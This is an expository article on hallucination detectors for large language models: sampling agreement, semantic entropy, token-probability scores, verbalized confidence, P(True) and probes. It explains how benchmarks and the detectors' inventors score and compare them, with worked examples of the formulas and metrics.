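# How sampling agreement compares with other hallucination detectors in benchmarks

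## The detectors and how a comparison is scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The result is usually fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false answer, or for a statement in a summary that the source document does not support. A hallucination detector scores a model's answers, giving higher scores to those more likely to be false or unsupported. A hospital, for instance, could withhold the highest-scoring answers or send them to a person to check.

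*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) implements nearly thirty detectors in one software package, and *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) runs sixteen side by side. Both papers respond to much the same problem. Researchers test detectors under different protocols, so figures from two papers are rarely comparable. To judge a claim that one detector beats another, readers need to know what each detector computes and how the experimenters turned its scores into a single figure.

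A detector's access to the model limits what it can compute. Some commercial services return only text. Others also return token probabilities, and someone who runs the model on their own hardware can read everything, including the hidden states (the vectors that the network passes from layer to layer). Li and colleagues call these three levels of access black-box, gray-box and white-box. Vashurin and colleagues use only black-box and white-box, and count access to token probabilities as white-box, so the same detector can have different labels in the two benchmarks.

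### Scores from token probabilities

Write $x$ for the question and $y$ for an answer of $L$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$. The probability that the model gives to the whole answer is the product of the probabilities it gave to the tokens, each conditional on the ones before:

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(y_l\mid y_{<l},x).$$

The simplest detector, sequence probability, uses $1-P(y\mid x)$ as its hallucination score. It needs one answer and its token probabilities, and requires almost no computation beyond generating the answer.

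Its obvious trouble is length. Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, so long answers look doubtful merely for being long. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the log-probability over the tokens before exponentiating:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left\{-\frac{1}{L}\log P(y\mid x)\right\}.$$

Suppose a three-token answer has token probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and a ten-token answer has 0.9 throughout. Their sequence probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so a detector that uses sequence probability ranks the long answer as riskier. Perplexity reverses the ranking, because the short answer has a perplexity of 1.16 and the long one 1.11.

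Which order is right depends on whether an answer's expected uncertainty varies with its length. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) interprets dividing by length as assuming that it does not. This assumption sometimes roughly holds. But when the expected answer is a name or a date, a long reply may well be a sign of error, and dividing by length hides it.

A related score, mean token entropy, uses the whole probability distribution at each position instead of only the probability of the chosen token. It is the entropy of that distribution (how evenly the probability is spread over the possible tokens), averaged over positions.

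All these scores mix up doubt about facts with doubt about wording. A model may split its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", which lowers its token probabilities even though both sentences state the same fact. Claim-conditioned probability, which Vashurin and colleagues include in their benchmark, tries to correct for this. For each token, the detector swaps in the model's other likely choices and uses a natural language inference model (a small classifier that labels whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither) to check how each swap affects the claim. It then divides the total probability of the choices that preserve the meaning by the total probability of those that either preserve or contradict it. Suppose the model continues "The first Winter Games took place in" with "1924", having given 0.5 to "1924", 0.3 to "1928"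 and 0.2 to "Chamonix". The place name neither entails nor contradicts the year, so it is left out, and the token scores 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. The hallucination score is one minus the product of the token scores across the claim.

Another way to use probabilities is to draw $K$ answers $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(K)}$ at random from the model and average how improbable each was. This estimates the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers, and dividing each log-probability by its answer's length $L_k$ gives length-normalized entropy:

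$$U_{\text{LN}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{L_k}\log P(y^{(k)}\mid x).$$

Length-normalized entropy uses several samples but never compares them with each other. The formula that Li and colleagues print for "LN-Entropy" averages sequence log-likelihoods without dividing by length. Unless their stored log-likelihoods were already divided by length, they tested plain sequence entropy and labeled it "LN-Entropy".

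### Scores from several samples

Sampling agreement instead assumes that a model should repeat an answer it has learned but vary its answers when it is guessing. The detector samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they disagree. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks others more often.

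To illustrate the whole family, suppose a model is asked what year the first Winter Olympics took place. Its main answer, the one a user would see, is "1924". Five further samples are "1924", "It was 1924", "The first Winter Games took place in 1924", "1928" and "1932". These five samples form groups of 3, 1 and 1 when sorted by meaning.

The most direct score asks how many samples back the main answer. Here three of five do, so agreement is 0.6 and the hallucination score is $1-0.6=0.4$. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, built a detector on this comparison for longer texts, where samples rarely match or differ as wholes. It takes the main answer sentence by sentence and checks each sentence against every sample. It needs only text, so it works on a model behind a commercial interface, and it comes in several variants that differ in how they measure support:

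- The BERTScore variant uses a similarity measure based on the vectors that a smaller language model assigns to words. For sentence $r_i$ it finds the most similar sentence $s^n_k$ in each of $N$ samples, and scores $1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\max_k B(r_i,s^n_k)$.
- The inference variant runs the kind of classifier described above, and averages the probability that a sample $S^n$ contradicts the sentence: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n P(\text{contradict}\mid r_i,S^n)$.
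- The prompt variant asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence, counts "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything unclear as 0.5, and averages.

Li and colleagues combine sentence scores into a score for the answer by taking the mean for the BERTScore variant and the maximum for the inference variant. With the maximum, one contradicted sentence is enough to give a long answer a high hallucination score, even when nine sound sentences would have lowered the mean. The two variants in that benchmark therefore differ in how they combine scores as well as in how they measure similarity.

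Lexical similarity drops the main answer and compares the samples with each other, by shared words:

$$\text{LexSim}=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{sim}(y^{(i)},y^{(j)}).$$

The similarity is typically ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, though not necessarily adjacent. Its usual form balances the lengths of the two texts. Low values signal a likely hallucination. This method also needs only text and no second model, but it misses much of the agreement in meaning when the wording differs. Among the five Olympic samples, 3 of the 10 pairs agree in meaning, but the average ROUGE-L over all the pairs is only 0.09, because "1924" and an eight-word sentence ending in "1924" share only one word.

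Semantic entropy is the repair that Kuhn and colleagues proposed. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers from the model.
2. Group those that mean the same. Two answers share a group when the inference classifier finds that each entails the other, with the question put in front of both, since "Paris" on its own is not a statement that could entail anything.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

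In their example, a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". If these count as three separate answers, the entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). Merging the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. The lower figure is more sensible because 90% of the probability is on answers that mean the same thing. Grouping also introduces errors. When the team labelled 300 generations by hand, they found that the classifier had judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 95.5% on CoQA (questions about a passage of text).

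The original version uses sequence likelihoods, summed within each group. A discrete version does without them and takes each group's share of the samples as its probability:

$$SE_{\text{discrete}}=-\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{K}\log\frac{n_m}{K},$$

where $n_m$ is the number of samples in group $m$ and $M$ the number of groups. For the Olympic question this is $-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.2\ln 0.2+0.2\ln 0.2)$, or about 0.95 nats. Five identical answers would give 0, and five different ones $\ln 5$, about 1.61. The discrete version needs only text from the model, plus the inference classifier.

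"Semantic entropy" with likelihoods turns out to be several formulas. Give the five Olympic samples sequence probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05, in the order above, so that the groups have summed probabilities $P_m$ of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05. The versions printed in three of the papers, and the one that only counts, then yield these values:

| Version | Formula | Value (nats) |
|---|---|---|
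| Kuhn and colleagues | $-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \log P_m$ | 1.94 |
| Vashurin and colleagues | $-\sum_m \frac{n_m}{K}\log P_m$ | 1.37 |
| Discrete | $-\sum_m \frac{n_m}{K}\log \frac{n_m}{K}$ | 0.95 |
| Li and colleagues | $-\sum_m q_m\log q_m$, with $q_m=P_m/\sum_j P_j$ | 0.63 |

The differences in score matter because the versions can also rank questions differently. For example, a second question might have five samples that split 3 and 2, with summed probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40. The formula of Li and colleagues gives it 0.69, which makes it more doubtful than the first question. The formula of Kuhn and colleagues gives it 0.86, which makes it much safer than the first. Kuhn and colleagues' printed estimator counts every group equally, so a single low-probability sample in its own group can raise the score sharply. Two benchmarks that both report on "semantic entropy" may therefore have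 tested detectors that rank questions differently.

Semantic entropy also differs from SelfCheckGPT-style agreement in that it measures the model's uncertainty about the question, rather than support for the main answer. If the main answer had been "1928", with the same five samples, agreement would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 and the hallucination score would rise from 0.4 to 0.8. Semantic entropy would stay at 0.95 because its calculation doesn't include the main answer. The hallucination score and semantic entropy usually rise and fall together, because the main answer tends to come from the largest group of samples. When it doesn't, only the hallucination score reflects the mismatch.

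Neither measure detects a consistent error, a wrong answer that the model repeats in nearly every sample. If the model had written "1928" six times, agreement would be perfect and entropy would be zero.

Several other detectors in the benchmarks work from text alone, starting with a table of similarities between all pairs of samples. The crudest counts the groups, which gives 3 in the example. The degree-matrix score is one minus the average entry of the table. If samples in the same group have similarity 1 and all others 0, then 11 of the 25 entries are 1 (each sample also matches itself) and the score is $1-11/25=0.56$. Another score uses the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the samples are connected by similarity. It equals the number of groups when similarities are 1 within groups and 0 between them, and gives fractional values when similarities are partial.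 Eccentricity places the samples as points in a space built from the same matrix and measures their distance from the centre.

SAR ("shifting attention to relevance") is a probability-based detector. It raises each sample's probability by the probabilities of the others, weighted by their similarity to it, without grouping the samples. It also gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning. Li and colleagues use only the sentence-level part of SAR to save computation.

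### Asking the model about its own answer

Verbalized confidence is a number $c$ between 0 and 1 that the model gives when asked how sure it is of its answer. The hallucination score is $1-c$. This method needs only the model's text output and at most one extra exchange.

Requests for a model's confidence vary a lot in wording. Vashurin and colleagues ask for the confidence together with the answer in some versions and in a second turn in others. Some versions ask for several guesses with a confidence for each, one lets the model reason before it answers, and one offers a list of phrases that the experimenters convert to numbers. Li and colleagues show the model its finished answer and ask for a single number. When their program cannot find a number in the reply, it records 0.5, so if a model formats its replies badly, many of its answers end up in the middle of the ranking.

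P(True) asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability of the token "True" in place of the stated verdict:

$$U_{\text{P(True)}}=1-P(\text{“True”}\mid x,y).$$

Another detector asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the score. This requires token probabilities and one more pass through the model. Vashurin and colleagues, who trace the idea to a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, also offer a version for models that return only text, which asks the question $K$ times and uses the share of "True" replies. Li and colleagues call their variant self-evaluation and have the model end with "Correct" or "Incorrect". If token probabilities are missing, they use the word itself, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

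Kuhn and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a different version of P(True). After up to ten worked examples, the prompt lists several sampled answers to the question and then asks whether the proposed answer is true. This version also requires sampling, and it lets the model use agreement among the samples in its judgment. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using the samples, and it provides little evidence about how well P(True) works without sampled answers.

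### Checking against documents, and reading hidden states

The detectors described so far use only the model. Evidence checking compares the answer with a document, which either came with the question (such as a passage to summarize) or has to be found by a search. For a long answer, evidence-checking methods usually split the text into claims, retrieve passages for each, and use a classifier or a language model to check whether the passages support the claim. The scoring formula varies between methods. A simple one runs an inference classifier with the document as premise and takes $1-P(\text{entail}\mid\text{document},\text{claim})$ as the score.

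Checking an answer against retrieved documents needs no access to the model that wrote it. It can also catch an error the model makes consistently, if the right document is retrieved. Manakul and colleagues presented their detector partly as a way to avoid external databases and the often complex modules that query them. Vashurin and colleagues add that these databases are generally incomplete.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to evaluate an answer. It can be the detector being tested, for example when it reads the document and gives a verdict. Experimenters can also use its verdicts to grade other detectors.

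Benchmarks with full access to a model often include detectors that use its hidden states. Some compare the hidden states of several samples. More commonly, experimenters train a small classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states of answers already marked correct or wrong, and use its output as the hallucination score. Unlike sampling and confidence scores, probes are given labelled examples, often from the same dataset they are tested on.

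### From answers to a performance figure

To compare detectors, experimenters first have a model answer a set of questions and label each answer "correct" or "wrong". Each detector then scores every answer without access to its label, and the experimenters use a performance measure to combine the detector's scores and the labels into one number. In a careful comparison, all detectors score the same answers, and those that need samples use the same set of samples. Li and colleagues store the answers and samples on disk for this purpose.

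The three teams use different labelling functions. Kuhn and colleagues call an answer correct when its ROUGE-L overlap with a reference answer exceeds 0.3. By that rule, "The first Winter Games took place in 1924" would count as wrong against the reference "1924", because the overlap is only 0.22. Such label errors can bias the final comparison. Li and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, as an LLM judge. The judge is given the question, the acceptable answers and any known wrong ones, and labels each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The team then drops abstentions, so if a model often says "I don't know", the test includes fewer of the questions that are hard for it. For most of their question sets, Vashurin and colleagues avoid a cut-off by keeping a graded quality score from a model trained to judge whether one text supports another.

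The most common performance measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of wrong answers that a detector flags against the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lax. The area has a much plainer meaning: it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen correct one. With $W$ the set of wrong answers, $C$ the set of correct ones, $|W|$ and $|C|$ their sizes and $s$ the score,

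$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|W||C|}\sum_{w\in W}\sum_{c\in C}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_w>s_c]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_w=s_c]\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not.

So one can compute it by counting pairs. Take three correct answers with scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with 0.5 and 0.9. There are six pairs of a wrong and a correct answer. The wrong answer at 0.9 beats all three correct ones; the one at 0.5 beats 0.1 and 0.3 but loses to 0.6. Five pairs of six are in the right order, and AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking 1. (The sentence in which Kuhn and colleagues define the measure has "correct" and "incorrect" the wrong way round, but they say in the same place that higher is better.)

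AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score or taking its logarithm does not change the result, so a detector that outputs an entropy in nats can be compared with one that outputs a probability between 0 and 1. AUROC also does not depend directly on how many of the answers are wrong. This makes it convenient for comparisons across datasets, but a user cannot tell from a good AUROC how many of the flagged answers will be false.

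The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR, is closer to that user's question. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. The curve plots one against the other as the threshold moves. Random scores give an area equal to the target class's share of the data, so an AUPR figure means little without that share. In the annotated sentences of Manakul and colleagues, this chance level is 72.96% when the target is non-factual sentences and 27.04% when it is factual ones.

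F1 combines precision and recall at a single threshold: $F_1=2\cdot\frac{\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$. In the five-answer example, flagging answers that score 0.5 or higher catches both wrong answers but also flags one correct one, for an F1 of 0.80. Flagging only those that score 0.7 or higher gives 0.67. F1 therefore depends on the chosen threshold as well as the detector.

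The prediction rejection ratio, the main measure of Vashurin and colleagues, imitates a system that refuses to answer. It discards answers from the highest hallucination score downwards, tracks the average quality of what remains, and compares the area under that curve with the areas for random discarding and for an oracle that always discards the worst answer first:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{AUC_{\text{detector}}-AUC_{\text{random}}}{AUC_{\text{oracle}}-AUC_{\text{random}}}.$$

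A score of 1 matches the oracle, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score means that the detector rejects the good answers first. The score can use graded quality, so nobody has to decide how much overlap makes an answer "correct", a cut-off that Vashurin and colleagues describe as quite arbitrary in earlier work.

Expected calibration error asks something else, namely whether a stated confidence can be taken at face value. A model that is 95% confident in a wrong verdict, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) put it in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, gives false assurance. To compute the error, one sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin:

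$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\right|.$$

If ten answers each have a stated confidence of 0.9 and six are correct, they contribute a gap of 0.3 between confidence and accuracy. Verbalized confidence can be used directly in this formula. An entropy of, say, 0.95 nats is not a probability of being right, so it must first be converted using a function fitted on labelled answers. Vashurin and colleagues fit a curve that always falls as uncertainty rises, which preserves the ranking of answers and so does not change AUROC.

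Measures can give conflicting results for the same detector in several ways. For example, a detector can be perfectly calibrated but no better than chance at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. If 60% of a model's answers are correct and it reports a confidence of 0.6 on every one, its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.5.

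## Comparisons published by the inventors of each detector

Most of these detectors first appeared in papers by their inventors, who also chose the models, questions, labels and competing detectors. Six such papers, published between 2022 and 2024, made the detectors well known. Their results are difficult to combine into one ranking because hardly any two of the papers tested the same detectors on the same kind of question.

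### Self-evaluation and entropy on short answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested P(True), the first of these detectors, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The tests were done at the AI company Anthropic on its own models, which had 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, a rough guide to its size). The tasks were trivia, filling in a missing word, arithmetic, school maths problems and short programs. Each model answered at temperature 1 and was then asked whether its answer was true. The researchers judged whether trivia answers were correct by comparing their text with the reference answer, maths problems by the final number, and programs by running tests on the code.

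Answers that the largest model rated above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own samples helped further, though less on programs and maths solutions than on short answers. Prompts with both the five samples and twenty worked examples always gave the best Brier score (the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better). More worked examples mainly improved calibration and did little for AUROC.

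The P(True) results include no other detector. In an appendix, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the average token loss of an answer and the entropy over 200 samples predict that the model knows the answer to a question, whereas they tested P(True) on whether one particular sample was correct. Because the labels differ, the paper does not directly compare P(True) with entropy. The AUROC figures in its tables, such as 0.864 on trivia, are for a separate classifier trained to predict from the question alone whether the model will get it right. When trained only on trivia, this classifier scored 0.606 on the missing-word task, compared with 0.853 when its training included that task.

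On the programming tasks in the appendix, entropy's AUROC fell as the models grew, because larger models wrote several different programs that were all correct. The team concluded that entropy was not a robust sign of what a model knows. But their entropy measure treated every wording as a separate answer. Semantic entropy, published seven months later, was designed to fix that flaw for ordinary language.

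Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of openly available models, using about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA and ten samples per question. With the 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.828 on TriviaQA, against 0.802 for length-normalized entropy. On CoQA the figures were 0.767 and 0.753. The TriviaQA gap means that, out of 1,000 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, semantic entropy gave the wrong answer the higher score in about 26 more pairs than length-normalized entropy did. Counting the distinct meanings among the samples gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA.

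Both entropies use sampled answers and their probabilities, so the gap between them mostly reflects the value of grouping answers by meaning. The comparison doesn't show whether sampling is worth the extra computation, because the baselines include no score from a single answer, such as perplexity. The closest baseline is the difference in probability between the model's two best answers, which scored 0.54 on CoQA with a 13-billion-parameter model. The baselines don't include verbalized confidence either.

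P(True) did so badly here that the team left it off their opening chart to avoid stretching the scale. However, they tested a weaker version than the original. Because of limited computing power, they used ten worked examples instead of Kadavath and colleagues' twenty. Their largest model also had 30 billion parameters instead of 52 billion. Self-evaluation had improved with model size in the original experiments, so the smaller model probably worsened P(True)'s results.

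Kuhn and colleagues tested the entropy baselines under more favorable conditions. Kadavath and colleagues had sampled at temperature 1, but Kuhn and colleagues found that 0.5 gave the best AUROC for both semantic and length-normalized entropy. At high temperatures on CoQA, length-normalized entropy outperformed semantic entropy. Many samples at temperature 1.5 were nonsense, and the classifier that groups them judged only 61% of a hand-checked set correctly.

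In the original tests of semantic entropy, an answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer exceeded 0.3. These labels matched hand checks of 200 answers per dataset 96% of the time on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA. Semantic entropy still beat length-normalized entropy under other word-overlap rules, but its lead on CoQA shrank from 0.014 to 0.002 when only exact matches counted as correct.

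Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) evaluated semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. Three of the four authors had also written the 2023 paper, so this was a second test by the inventors. They tested claims in generated biographies as well as short answers. They also narrowed what the method is supposed to detect to "confabulations", meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. This definition reasonably excludes consistent errors, but a benchmark that labels answers only as correct or wrong still counts every consistent error against the detector.

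*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review for medical readers, reports that the method in the *Nature* paper consistently outperformed token-level confidence measures on both open-domain questions and long texts. It adds that the method is readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows. That claim goes well beyond what the comparison supports, because a hospital would also need to know how often its own model repeats the same wrong answer and how many good answers would be lost at a given threshold.

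### Sampling against token probabilities in GPT-3's biographies

*SelfCheckGPT* compared detectors on longer texts. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages on subjects from the WikiBio dataset, mostly people. They labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found major inaccuracies in 39.9%, minor ones in 33.1% and none in 27.0%. Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences, and the team used the harsher label when the two disagreed. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement on whether a sentence was accurate or inaccurate was 0.748, where 1 is perfect agreement.

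The detectors compared each sentence with 20 samples drawn at temperature 1. Besides the BERTScore, inference and prompt variants, there was one that writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers. Another counts words across the samples and the main text, then scores a sentence by its rarest word. The rivals were GPT-3's own token probabilities and entropies, and those of other models standing in for it. The main results, all multiplied by 100, were:

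| Detector | AUPR, non-factual sentences | AUPR, factual sentences | Correlation with human scores, whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 72.96 | 27.04 | – |
| Token probability, average | 83.21 | 53.97 | 57.04 |
| Token probability, least likely token | 87.51 | 50.46 | 57.83 |
| BERTScore variant | 81.96 | 44.23 | 58.18 |
| Question-answering variant | 84.26 | 48.14 | 61.07 |
| Rarest-word variant | 85.63 | 58.47 | 64.71 |
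| Inference variant | 92.50 | 66.08 | 74.14 |
| Prompt variant | 93.42 | 67.09 | 78.32 |

The inference and prompt variants beat token probabilities in every column. The other three variants also beat them on whole passages, but for finding non-factual sentences, all three do worse than the probability of the least likely token, which needs no extra samples.

The two clear winners also use a capable second model to judge the text. In the prompt variant this was ChatGPT, which is newer than GPT-3, the model under test. To see how much that mattered, Manakul and colleagues repeated the test with four samples, using each model as the checker. The correlation was 76.47 with ChatGPT and 73.11 with GPT-3 checking its own text, so most of the advantage over token probabilities remained.

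They didn't test the checker without samples by asking it only whether each sentence was true. That control would have shown how much the samples helped beyond the checker's own knowledge of the subject. They cite P(True) and semantic entropy but didn't test either (semantic entropy had appeared only a month earlier). The entropy baseline was also weaker than it might have been, because GPT-3's API returned probabilities for only the top five tokens at each position.

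The prompt variant's correlation rose to 85.90 when the team replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article.

### Stated confidence against sampling

By 2023 the most widely used models were chat models, which developers train further on human ratings of their answers. This training can damage the calibration of token probabilities, and many providers did not show those probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether such models could instead state how confident they were. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat, with 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ (school science) and 817 from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions.

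The main baseline was a simple form of sampling agreement. The team drew ten answers, used a language model to decide which were equivalent, and took the share of the most common answer as the confidence. An LLM judge provided the correctness labels. The team used GPT-4 as the judge on TriviaQA, because GPT-3.5 had disagreed too often with a human evaluator there, and GPT-3.5 on the other two datasets.

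Stated confidence was clearly better calibrated than sampling agreement. When GPT-4 was prompted to give four guesses with a probability for each, its calibration error on SciQ was 0.056, compared with 0.219 for sampling agreement. This prompt had the lower error in 14 of the 15 combinations of five models and three datasets. Rescaling the confidences with one parameter fitted on labelled data did not remove the advantage.

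The ranking results are much closer. Tian and colleagues keep the most confident answers, plot their accuracy against the share kept, and report the area under that curve as "AUC", which is different from AUROC. By this measure, the four-guess prompt beats sampling agreement in only 8 of the 15 cases. It loses on all three datasets for Claude 1, and on TriviaQA and SciQ for Llama 2. The prompt wins 8 cases when it asks for one guess and 7 when it asks for two.

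Even this AUC is an imperfect test of ranking, because it also depends on how many answers are correct. A model that is right 90% of the time would score about 0.9 with random confidences. The two detectors also rate different answers, since sampling agreement rates the most common of ten answers and the prompt rates the model's own top guess. If the most common answer were correct more often, sampling agreement would get a higher AUC even if it were no better at detecting errors.

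The two methods were also tuned unequally. The team tried nine ways of asking GPT-3.5 for its confidence but only one way of measuring agreement, with the sampling settings at their defaults (using twenty samples instead of ten made no meaningful difference). On SciQ, the nine had calibration errors from 0.064 to 0.340, while sampling agreement scored 0.256. Picking the best of the nine after seeing the results biases the comparison toward stated confidence.

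They also ran P(True) on GPT-3.5, estimating the probability of "True" from repeated verdicts. Its AUC was lower than sampling agreement's on all three datasets (0.826 against 0.869 on TriviaQA, for example). This gives some independent support to the earlier finding against P(True), though this prompt had no worked examples. The paper's entropy baseline is harder to use as evidence because its scores may have been sorted in the wrong order. It scored 0.547 on TriviaQA, where a random ordering would score roughly the model's accuracy. That accuracy must have been above 0.5 for sampling agreement to reach 0.869, and was probably well above it, so the entropy baseline probably did worse than random.

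*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared stated confidence with sampling on reasoning problems involving arithmetic, common sense, dates, object counting, law and business ethics. It tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 70B. Most answers were numbers, letters, or yes or no, which leaves much less room for labelling errors caused by differences in wording.

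On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the stated confidences were mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and accuracy was much lower than that. Better prompts, including the several-guesses prompt that Tian and colleagues used, could reduce the calibration error a lot, but telling right answers from wrong ones stayed difficult. Drawing several answers and combining them helped with that second problem. One combination was the plain share of samples that match the answer. Another weighted each sample by its stated confidence:

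$$C=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat Y_i=\tilde Y]\,C_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M}C_i},$$

where $\tilde Y$ is the answer under test, $\hat Y_i$ is one of $M$ samples and $C_i$ is the confidence that came with it. If two samples match the answer with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and a third contradicts it with 0.5, the plain share is 0.67 and the weighted score 0.77.

Xiong and colleagues found no technique that consistently beat the others. Methods with access to the model's internals did better than text-only ones, but they call the gap narrow, "0.522 to 0.605 in AUROC". An AUROC of 0.522 is barely above chance, so the gap is narrow mostly because both approaches did poorly. They did not include a detector based on entropy over meanings, though grouping answers by meaning would change little with answers this short.

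### Where the papers disagree

On their face, the papers contradict each other about three pairs of detectors.

| Pair | One result | The contrary result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence and sampling agreement | Tian and colleagues: stated confidence is better calibrated | Xiong and colleagues: stated confidence is overconfident, and sampling helps to separate right from wrong | Calibration on factual questions in one, mainly ranking on reasoning problems in the other |
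| P(True) and entropy over samples | Kadavath and colleagues: P(True) improves with model size, while entropy gets worse on code | Kuhn and colleagues: semantic entropy is far ahead of P(True) and improves with size | Smaller models and fewer worked examples for P(True) in the second; no grouping by meaning in the first |
| Token probabilities and text-only detectors | *SelfCheckGPT*: the best sampling variants beat token probabilities | Xiong and colleagues: methods with internal access do better | Biographies and a strong second model in one, short reasoning answers in the other |

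The disagreement over verbalized confidence largely disappears when calibration and ranking are considered separately. Suppose a chat model gives the same answer in all ten samples for most questions and is right on 80% of them. Agreement then assigns those questions a confidence of 1.0, which is badly calibrated, yet it may still give lower scores to the few questions where the model's answers vary. Training on human ratings makes this pattern more likely, since it tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few outputs. Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed their chat model's calibration on multiple-choice and similar tests. Tian and colleagues did not try a higher temperature for their ten samples. Their later rescaling can't make up for that, because it gives every question with ten identical answers the same confidence.

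### The problem with inventors' own baselines

These comparisons can favour the new method even when its inventors act in good faith. Inventors know their own method best and usually spend more effort on it. They run the rivals that exist at the time, on whatever hardware or interface they have. This may have affected the comparisons that used a ten-example P(True) and that tested nine prompts against one form of agreement. Readers can rarely tell how large the advantage is, because nobody reports how well a rival would have performed with equal care.

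Some results are stronger evidence than the inventors' headline wins. When one team compares two scores on the same samples and labels, as with semantic and length-normalized entropy, a poor implementation of the rival method is unlikely to explain the difference. Results that go against the inventors' interest also deserve more trust. Tian and colleagues reported the losses for Claude 1, and Manakul and colleagues published a table in which three of their five variants lose to a single token probability.

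These papers can show that a method works on certain models and questions, but they can't establish a general ranking of the detectors. None of the five papers from 2022 and 2023 compared all four of P(True), semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and verbalized confidence. Combining results across papers doesn't give a ranking either. Semantic entropy beat P(True) on OPT, and the better prompts for verbalized confidence beat P(True) on GPT-3.5, but these results don't show whether semantic entropy beats verbalized confidence on either model.

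## Comparisons on proprietary, reasoning and agentic models

Most large benchmarks use open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, because a university can run them on its own machines and inspect their internals. The models that most people use are stronger, and outsiders can reach them only through an interface that the owner controls. Detector rankings from the small models may not carry over, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and the remaining ones could be different, such as consistent errors where a weaker model would have guessed. The interface also limits which detectors outsiders can run.

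### What a closed interface rules out

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) compared sampling agreement, token-probability scores and LLM judges on commercial models. An early version of the paper used GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, but they could run the token-probability scores only on Gemini because their access to GPT-3.5 didn't include token probabilities.

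Some services return probabilities for just the few likeliest tokens at each position. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), who tested newer models in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, compute token entropy from the top $K$ tokens alone:

$$\text{TE@}K=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k.$$

Truncation can leave out most of the entropy. Suppose the top five tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and a thousand others share the remaining 0.25 equally. The top five contribute 1.03 nats and the others 2.07, so the truncated score omits two thirds of the total.

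Probes also cannot be used on a proprietary model, because users have no access to its internal states. If the service returns only text, P(True) can be estimated only by asking the model repeatedly whether the answer is true.

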